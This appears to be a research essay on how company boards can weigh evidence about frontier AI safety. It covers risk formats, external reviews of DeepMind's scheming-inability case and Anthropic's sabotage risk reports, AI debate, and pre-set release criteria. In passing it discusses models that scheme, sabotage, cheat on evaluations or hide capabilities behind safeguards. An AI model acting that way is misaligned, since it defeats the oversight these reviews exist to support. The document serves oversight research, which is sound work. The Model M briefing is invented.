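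A developer could prevent most of this confusion with two sentences estimating the risk from the new model and from the previous one. For example, it could write that staff put the yearly chance of a specified kind of harm between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for the new model, and that the range for the same harm was 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 for the previous one. These estimates might be little better than guesses, but readers would know what staff had guessed and could ask why the estimate had risen tenfold.

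### Counts, ranges and trust

Percentages can also mislead, especially when a reader has to combine several of them. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of attempts to misuse a model and wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse. Only about one alert in 100 is real, though many people would expect nearly all of them to be. Counts make this easier to see. Out of a million conversations, 100 are attempts at misuse, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones, so the company needs enough staff to check about 10,000 alerts.

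In 1998, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors problems about medical tests. The doctors reasoned correctly in 10% of cases when the problems used percentages and in 46% when they used counts of people, which psychologists call natural frequencies. This evidence comes from medicine, but directors face the same arithmetic when they hear how often a safety test is wrong.

Staff may hesitate to give a range instead of a single figure for fear of looking incompetent. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this concern in five experiments, published in 2020, with 5,780 people in total. One experiment ran on the BBC News website. Participants read about figures such as the unemployment rate, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly. A vague remark that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced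 trust more.

This is a good reason to prefer "between 2% and 6%" to "about 4%, though this is uncertain". However, the participants had no decision to make, and official statistics have a long record that AI evaluations lack. Trust is also the wrong goal if the evidence is poor, because a board that trusts a weak evaluation less after seeing its range has understood it better.

A range covers only the uncertainties included in its calculation, so it can mislead decision-makers about how much is unknown. For example, METR's range of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon left out the choice of how to score cheating. The label on a range should therefore state the largest uncertainty that the range leaves out.

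### Do readers decide better with a shorter document?

Researchers have begun to test shorter formats for AI risk information. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a one-page summary of an AI system's uses, data, benefits, risks and safeguards, and compares it with a full report on the same system in a study of 235 people. Each participant used the card for one of two supermarket systems and the report for the other. One system let customers pay by face recognition, and the other read number plates in the car park. Participants then wrote an email supporting or opposing the system.

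| | Usability out of 100, card and report | Email quality out of 5, card and report | Average time, card and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers (65) | 67 and 59 | 3.53 and 2.17 | 6 min 5 s and 7 min 40 s |
| Compliance staff (65) | 69 and 58 | 3.59 and 2.31 | 7 min 24 s and 9 min 55 s |
| General public (105) | 63 and 49 | 2.92 and 1.91 | 5 min 26 s and 6 min 34 s |

People liked the card more, worked faster with it and wrote emails that were rated higher. Two of the researchers rated the emails without knowing which document each writer had used, so the ratings are more informative than the participants' own opinions. But they rated how well each email argued, not whether its recommendation was right. Emails earned marks for covering topics such as risks, safeguards and benefits, which the card listed under separate headings, so a writer could score well by working through the headings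 even if the shop should not have used the face-recognition system.

Some participants also worried about what the card left out, including one developer who found it so simple that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues agree that cards should not replace detailed reports. A company could also change how worried its directors are by changing the card's colours. The researchers cite evidence that red makes people think a risk is greater, and that people struggle to tell whether orange or yellow signals more danger.

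Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, address a different problem. Readers usually see a test score without knowing where it came from. The team built a website that gathers about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. They also interviewed 10 or 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff (the paper gives both numbers). The policy staff said they had little time to piece together technical details and wanted clear conclusions, so the site has a plain-language summary as well as a research view. The summary covers what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Where the research view lists missing settings, readers of the summary learn that nobody has documented how the evaluators prompted the model.

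Readers normally have to take scores on trust, because the website has results from only one party for about 98% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. On one benchmark, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%. A director who saw only one of these scores would have had no reason to doubt it.

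The people interviewed were generally positive, and one called the time the cards save "huge". However, the researchers recruited them through their own contacts and have not yet systematically tested how well people use the cards. They also warn about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete documentation as evidence of good evaluation, even though a badly designed test can have a complete card.

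Neither study shows that people make better deployment decisions with a card. To test this, researchers would need cases with a known right answer, such as a pair of models in which one is sound and the other has a serious fault that the full report reveals. A good card would lead more readers to reject the faulty model without leading more to reject the sound one. If readers approved both models faster and with more confidence, the card would be harmful, even though readers might like it.

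### Showing executives how sure to be

Barrett and colleagues recommend giving executives a picture with four ratings: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and the calculated confidence in the claim. Agreement would count as high only if the assessors had different incentives, so a developer could not get a high agreement rating by polling its own staff. In their example for a cyber safety case, the calculated confidence is low, and they expect the executive to ask questions as a result.

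Four ratings are better than one because they show where the weakness is. But an executive can't tell from the picture what to do if three ratings are good and the calculated confidence is low. She might reasonably see the low figure as a warning, but she might also dismiss it because Barrett and colleagues themselves do not trust such figures as absolute values. Someone would have to explain in words which doubts had lowered the figure.

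They suggest adding a statement, signed by the person who examined the case, confirming that the reasoning runs clearly from the evidence to the claim and that the examiner has actively looked for doubts and identified what evidence could disprove the claim. Knowing what could disprove the claim is especially useful to a non-expert, who can later find out whether that evidence has appeared. The briefing should also define "unacceptable risk", for example as more than a stated probability of losing a stated number of lives or billions of dollars.

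Barrett and colleagues advise stating the chance of harm rather than the chance of no harm, because people are more willing to take a drug when told it has "a 90% chance of no side effects" than when told it has "a 10% chance of side effects". This suits a decision-maker who only wants to avoid false approvals. A board that also wants to avoid false refusals should see both the successes and the failures, as in "10 of every 100 attempts succeeded and 90 failed", so that the wording does not bias its decision.

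They also favour a curve that shows how likely each level of harm is, since "a 10% risk" doesn't show whether the harm would be moderate or enormous. Their own analysis could not produce such a curve. If a developer drew one from guesses, the board could mistake it for a measurement, so the developer should label it with who made the guesses and how far they disagreed.

Finally, Barrett and colleagues want developers to test whether people understand their message, using randomised trials, focus groups or usability studies, and want those who designed the message to stay out of the feedback rounds. A board of ten is too small for a randomised trial, but a company could try different drafts on directors of other companies. It could also borrow teach-back from medicine, where doctors ask patients to explain advice in their own words. Before discussing a release, each director could write down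 how likely the model is to be unsafe, according to the briefing, and what the strongest doubt is. If the answers ranged from 0.1% to 20%, the directors would be about to repeat the mistake Kent found among his colleagues.

### A briefing on Model M

The board of Model M could receive a half page like the one below. The details are invented, including that the evaluators had only ten ideas and reworded each 30 times.

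| | Briefing to the board |
|---|---|
| Advice | Do not approve general release yet. Approve release to twenty vetted laboratories, with staff reviewing how they use the model. |
| Claim | General release would add less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 or more people. |
| How sure we are | About 95%. Individual reviewers' answers ranged from 85% to 98%. The board requires more than 99% for general release, and 83% for limited release because less is at stake. |
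| Evidence | Evaluators tried 300 times to get help with a serious attack and always failed. They used ten methods and reworded each one 30 times. The results do not rule out a success rate of 1%, or of 26% if rewording added nothing. |
| Strongest doubt | An attacker may find an eleventh method that works and share it with others. |
| Not tested | Requests in languages other than English, and the model without its safeguards. We do not know whether it lacks the dangerous knowledge or withholds it. |
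| What would change our advice | We would reconsider general release if a new team tried many different methods, in several languages and without the safeguards, and also failed. We would advise withholding the model from everyone if any attempt produced usable help. |

Management could instead have written, "Model M passed all 300 misuse tests, so the risk is very low." The first half of that sentence is accurate, but a reader would probably imagine 300 different tests. The second half depends on the inference that attackers will fail because the evaluators did. This is the most doubtful step, and the sentence covers it with the word "so". A director could not compare "very low" with the board's standard because it gives no number, and the sentence doesn't mention the option of a limited release.

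An opponent of the release could mislead the board just as easily by presenting an upper limit as a forecast: "Tests show that Model M could help attackers 10,000 times in every million attempts."

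## Which review procedures help a non-expert decide well?

Even an honest briefing leaves out whatever its writers failed to notice. A board can look for those omissions by asking outsiders to examine the safety case, paying someone to argue against release, or consulting a committee of experts. It can also check whether its directors understood what they read.

### Reading a safety case from outside

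In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with the company, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

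The safety case never defined "severe harm". DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers replied that until society does, the company has to say what scale of harm its argument covers. They defined severe harm themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Without a definition, a director who accepted the argument would not know whether a $500 million accident would prove it wrong.

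The reviewers also could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to release the model. Google's model card cited it, but DeepMind might have meant it only as research. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. In the abstract, the models were "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, but in the diagram of the argument, the model "could not" cause it. A careful reader with no technical training could have spotted all of these problems.

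Other problems took more knowledge to find. A key premise was that a model could cause severe harm only if it had a basic awareness of its situation and could act as covertly as the most skilled people. DeepMind supported this by claiming that ordinary supervision stops people from causing severe harm. It described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found little more than a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

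A search for counter-examples found two, and in both a single change got past ordinary controls and did the damage without anyone at the company having to hide anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

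The CrowdStrike case is a good counter-example to the premise as written. The Knight Capital case does not show that ordinary supervision can miss severe harm, because the loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion minimum for such harm. Both cases were accidents, while most of DeepMind's text concerned deliberate harm. DeepMind could respond by limiting its claim to deliberate harm, but a decision-maker could then not use the safety case to judge the risk from mistakes.

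The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant skills on tasks the company designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in real use.

Before the detailed analysis began, each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Between them, they noticed many of the problems that the later analysis set out in more detail. Those with more experience of AI, AI evaluations and safety assurance noticed the problems more easily. This evidence comes from six people and includes no figures, but it suggests that a board short of time could get much of the benefit of a detailed analysis by having a few experienced people read the case separately. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

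No one knows whether the review would have improved anyone's decision. The team set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which counteracts the developer's bias but may also lead reviewers to overstate faults. Bloomfield also helped create Assurance 2.0, the method the review was meant to demonstrate. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field and that DeepMind's case was unusually explicit.

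### Reviewers with access to the company

METR has had much better access to Anthropic. In 2025 and 2026 it reviewed the company's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own unwanted actions contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report, asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and requested details on five subjects.

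One of those requests exposed a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Outsiders reading only published documents could not have corrected this answer. After several rounds of revision, the number of significant issues METR listed fell from six to three, and the number of minor ones from 17 to nine.

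METR still had to take a lot on trust. To check for misrepresentation, it wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but it interviewed only one before it finished. It also could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the model Opus 4.6, took about three weeks and involved more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but it found several supporting claims weak. Anthropic privately told METR about faults in one of its experiments. The faults meant the result was probably less worrying than reported, but they made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in the other experiments.

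Another review shows why agreement with a conclusion can mislead a non-expert. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees would have chosen it even if each had thought the chance was 40%.

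Five employees initially gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic's staff messaged them to clarify, and four then chose "unlikely". The fifth never directly answered the question, yet the company reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed this out, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it. METR also suggested adding an answer option for a chance below 1%.

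METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but called the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". It relied instead on its own evaluations and on the fact that, in months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. A director could easily miss METR's objection to the evidence, because METR marked the conclusion "Agree" and the adequacy of information "Sufficient" in its summary table. "Sufficient" here means only that Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly.

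A review published after release can improve the next report, but it comes too late to prevent a false approval. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR published its sabotage review in March and its research review in May. METR relied partly on a record of public use, which a board deciding on release day would not have had. METR said that without this record it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about automated research.

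Anthropic also had the power to veto publication of both 2026 reviews, but did not use it. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the developer remove only sensitive details. Until that happens, readers will see only the reviews that the developer allows.

Even a detailed review may reach decision-makers as a single line. In the overview of its Mythos 5 system card, for example, Anthropic reports that METR's testing "was consistent with" the company's conclusion about automated research. As the Opus 4.6 review showed, an outside reviewer can agree with a conclusion but reject the argument for it. The board should ask METR, or whoever did the work, whether the developer's evidence would have been enough by itself to support the conclusion.

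Reviewers without special access can be useful. MCNAIR, which examined Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks from Mythos 5.1, noted that, as far as it knew, the newest automated test for the higher weapons threshold dated from May 2026. It urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outsiders and to commission independent risk assessments. But just reading the reports is a lot of work. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the August 2026 report as 186 pages of almost entirely new material, and more will follow every few months.

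### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could examine test records while the company is still deciding, and could ask the people who ran a survey what happened when they followed up on the answers. This would fix the timing of METR's reviews, which is their worst weakness.

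Embedded evaluators may come to see things as the company does. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners at large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study its supervision, and he found that examiners had been too deferential to the banks. AI companies could reduce this danger by rotating evaluators and letting someone else choose and pay them. The pledges will be worth much more if evaluators can also report directly to the board and publish their disagreements.

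### Commissioning the case against release

A counter-case combines doubts into a single argument that the evidence does not justify release. Doubts that are only listed can look manageable because management can answer each one separately. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case wrote three counter-cases. In one, they argued that the evaluations could not support the claim because the set of tests was narrow, some tests overlapped, and it was unclear which system DeepMind had tested. No single weakness was decisive, but together they made the claim much harder to accept.

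For Model M, the author could combine the doubts in the board's briefing, such as the narrow range of methods and languages, to argue that attackers will probably succeed. Management would then have to explain why the test results should hold in the real world, rather than repeat that all 300 attempts failed.

The best evidence for having someone write the case against deployment comes from research on group decisions. In an experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that included a real dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Real dissent led to more original thinking. A board should therefore choose an author who doubts that the model is safe, and pay for their time whatever the board decides. The procedure becomes a formality if everyone knows that the author privately agrees with management. An author who never concedes a point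 can mislead the board into rejecting a safe model.

Companies can do a version of this internally. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team writes its own review of the company's sabotage reports, and METR received drafts of those reviews. Staff can see more than outsiders, but opposing a launch is riskier for them.

### Advisory committees

When the FDA is unsure about a drug, it can consult a committee of outside doctors, statisticians and other specialists. The members read briefing papers from the company and from the agency's own reviewers, question both sides in public, and hear from patients. They all vote at the same time, so that nobody can copy an earlier vote, and then explain their votes. The FDA makes the final decision.

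This arrangement suits non-expert decision-makers because they can watch specialists question each other and see how far they disagree. The committee needs a narrow question that specialists can answer, such as "Do these tests show that attackers would succeed in fewer than one attempt in 10,000?" The question "Is Model M safe?" is too broad because it mixes facts with judgements about acceptable risk.

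Audrey Zhang and colleagues found that between 2008 and 2015 the FDA went against 22% of its advisory committees' recommendations, usually by being stricter. The most controversial recent exception was the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In November 2020, ten of 11 committee members voted that the drug's one favourable trial could not serve as the main evidence that it worked, and one voted "uncertain". The FDA approved the drug seven months later, and three members resigned. The public vote still made the agency explain why it disagreed.

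Finding independent members would be difficult in AI, since so many specialists have ties to developers. A 2014 study of FDA committees by Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members with financial ties only to the company behind the drug were more likely to vote for it, but members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. This is mildly encouraging, but ties to rival AI companies may not offset each other in the same way, since all of the companies could gain from a lenient precedent.

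### Debates between AI systems

Another idea is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about short stories. Two models read the story and argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. The judge could not read the story but saw quotations the debaters chose, and software confirmed which were genuine.

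After a debate, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Debate raised the accuracy of weaker AI models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. This is reassuring because a single persuasive adviser can mislead people. In an earlier experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, which used human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

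Other results are less encouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions of this kind. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming, with weaker AI models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. But debate clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

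People with strong opinions also benefit less from debate. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge disputed claims about Covid-19. Debate improved accuracy more than a single adviser did, but the gain was about 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views and about five for sceptics. A director who has already decided that a model is safe may learn less from a debate than an undecided one.

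Safety cases raise another problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that an honest opponent may be unable to find. The judge then hears a detailed argument from one side while the other insists, without proof, that it must be wrong.

A board that wanted to try AI debate would need an equivalent of the verified quotations, such as independently confirmed test records, and a question whose answer is in those records. Debaters in the experiments could find every answer in the story, but they could not look up how many attackers will try to misuse Model M next year. Nobody in these experiments judged a safety case, so for now AI debate is better suited to generating questions for human reviewers than to deciding whether to release a model.

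### Testing the decision-maker

A board can commission an excellent review and still not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that time pressure and AI-written documents make this more likely, because a polished safety case no longer shows that anyone has thought it through. They propose that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, arguing that they understand enough to make this decision.

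The statement covers four things the decision-maker has to understand:

- the argument and evidence that the system is safe
- the system itself and the setting in which people will use it
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong
- why this is the right decision to be making, rather than some alternative

The last one can undermine the other three. A director might understand everything about a general release of Model M but never ask why management did not propose a limited release.

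For each of the four, the decision-maker has to show that she can trace the reasoning, explain it in her own words, predict how the argument would change if a fact changed, challenge the argument, and say how it could be revised. An examiner could test the first two abilities by asking her to defend the argument without help from AI. The examiner could test her ability to challenge an argument by giving her a plausible AI-written one that contains a mistake.

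A non-expert decision-maker can defer to specialists, but she has to state where she does so and why she trusts them. She also keeps a list of what she does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. A director considering Model M might write:

| What I do not understand | Does my decision depend on it? | What I will do |
|---|---|---|
| How the software recorded the 300 attempts | No, provided the records are accurate | Note it and move on |
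| Whether the ten methods resemble what attackers would try | Yes | Ask an outside red team, and record why I trust it |
| Whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or withholds it | Yes | Refuse general release until someone tests it without safeguards |

The register is probably the most useful part, because it prevents a director from treating every gap as equally serious or from hiding the serious ones. Some evidence from psychology also supports making people explain things. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain how the devices worked.

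Barrett and colleagues tried the method only in role-play. Four people spent 12 weeks on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose chief executive wanted to use an AI programming assistant to write code for robots that work beside people. The team considered relying on DeepMind's safety case for Gemini, but that case concerned Google's internal use and severe harm, which the team took to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team changed the decision from approving the assistant to paying for better controls and more evidence.

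Writing the statements made team members admit to gaps in their understanding of an argument they had worked on themselves. But nobody took the tests, and nobody has shown that the method works on real executives. A busy director could have staff write the statement for her and still not understand the argument, so an outsider would have to question her in person.

Deference can also form a chain. A chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If each of these three judgements about whom to rely on has an independent 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all three are sound is 73%. Barrett and colleagues leave open how an executive could show that such a chain is trustworthy. The executive could partly address this by asking the engineers a few questions directly.

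### Setting the criteria before the results arrive

The follow-up messages in Anthropic's survey may have corrected real misunderstandings, but the staff who sent them had already seen which answers were inconvenient. A board can avoid this problem by deciding what counts as a pass before anyone runs the tests. For Model M, it could require at least 30 different methods in three languages, agree that a single usable answer would stop the release, and specify how evaluators should treat ambiguous answers.

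One reason not to let management choose how to analyse the results is that the choice makes an unsafe model more likely to look safe. If such a model has a 20% chance of looking safe under any one reasonable analysis, and management can choose among five independent analyses, there is a 67% chance that at least one will make the model look safe. Real analyses overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 20%.

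Evidence from medicine suggests that fewer trials report a benefit when researchers must register their main measure of success in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration was not required, reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

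Developers often don't specify what evidence would count against their safety claims. METR complained that Anthropic never said how much misaligned behaviour would be incompatible with its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. Without a stated limit, the company could treat almost any number of incidents as acceptable.

Fixed criteria can also be wrong. The tests may be faulty, or a model may show an alarming behaviour that nobody listed, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. The board should be able to depart from its criteria, but only if it records the reason and has someone outside the project review the decision. It should also be more willing to depart from them to block a release than to approve a model that failed, at least when a false approval would do much more harm than a false refusal.

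### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing long safety cases by hand is slow, and one for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to review three safety cases, for two car systems and a pump that gives patients painkillers, and one security case for messaging software. The models applied four criteria, such as whether each claim had evidence and whether the argument was convincing. The study used three kinds of instructions and repeated each review five times, producing 960 reviews in total.

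Some of the language models' reviews were useful. The safety case for a drug pump gave no evidence for its claim that the designers had dealt with the risk of overdose. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Detailed instructions made reviews much more informative. On a scale where 1 is best, GPT-4.1's reviews of one criterion scored 3.6 for informativeness after a simple request and 1.25 after step-by-step instructions with an example.

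The models gave similar average ratings but barely agreed on individual ones. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means about as much as chance would produce, their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. This measure can understate agreement when most ratings are close together, as these were, but the low values are still a reason not to rely on one model's score. All four models also sometimes invented parts of the documents or failed to list every duplicated label, a task a simple program could do.

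The study gives little evidence about whether the models found the faults that matter, because it had no agreed list of correct answers and so relied on one of the paper's co-authors to rate all the reviews. None of the documents concerned an advanced AI model, and much more capable language models have appeared since. A fair test now would be to plant known faults in several safety cases, then count how many of them each model finds and how many faults it invents.

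Until someone does this, a board can use language models to find missing evidence and suggest doubts, with a person checking each point. The board should not treat a review that finds no problems as evidence of safety. If the developer used the same model to write the safety case, the model may miss the same problems when reviewing it.

### Choosing with limited time and money

Suppose the board reviewing Model M has three weeks. It could spend the first day setting its criteria, which takes little effort. Three experienced outsiders could then read the safety case separately, and the one with the most serious doubts could write a short counter-case. Before voting, each director could explain the safety case's argument to one of the outsiders and list what she does not understand. The board could use a language model throughout to look for gaps. It would not have time to organise an advisory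 committee.

The table compares the procedures. The times for counter-cases, committees and understanding statements are rough estimates.

| Procedure | Cost and time | Independence | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of published documents | About four person-months over three months, for DeepMind's case | High, but reviewers see only what the developer publishes | One detailed review found many gaps. Nobody measured its effect on decisions |
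| Outside review with access | Three to ten weeks for METR, plus the developer's time | Moderate, since the developer grants access and may hold a veto | Anthropic corrected or clarified its reports, but METR published after release |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuous, and probably the most expensive | Good at first, but may weaken over time | No results for AI yet, and a warning from banking |
| Commissioned counter-case | Days to weeks | Depends on who chooses the author | Experiments on group decisions favour real dissenters |
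| Advisory committee | Weeks or months to arrange, a day or two to meet | High if members have few ties to developers | Long use for drugs, but regulators can overrule it |
| AI debate | Minutes to hours, and cheap | Depends on who supplies the models and records | Good results on questions about texts, mixed results elsewhere, none on safety cases |
| Personal Understanding Statement | Hours or days of the decision-maker's time | Low unless an outsider asks the questions | Role-play only |
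| Criteria fixed in advance | One meeting before testing | High if the board publishes them | Supporting evidence from medicine, none from AI releases |
| Review by language models | Minutes, and the cheapest | Low if the developer runs the review or used the same model to write the case | One study of older models, with little agreement between them |
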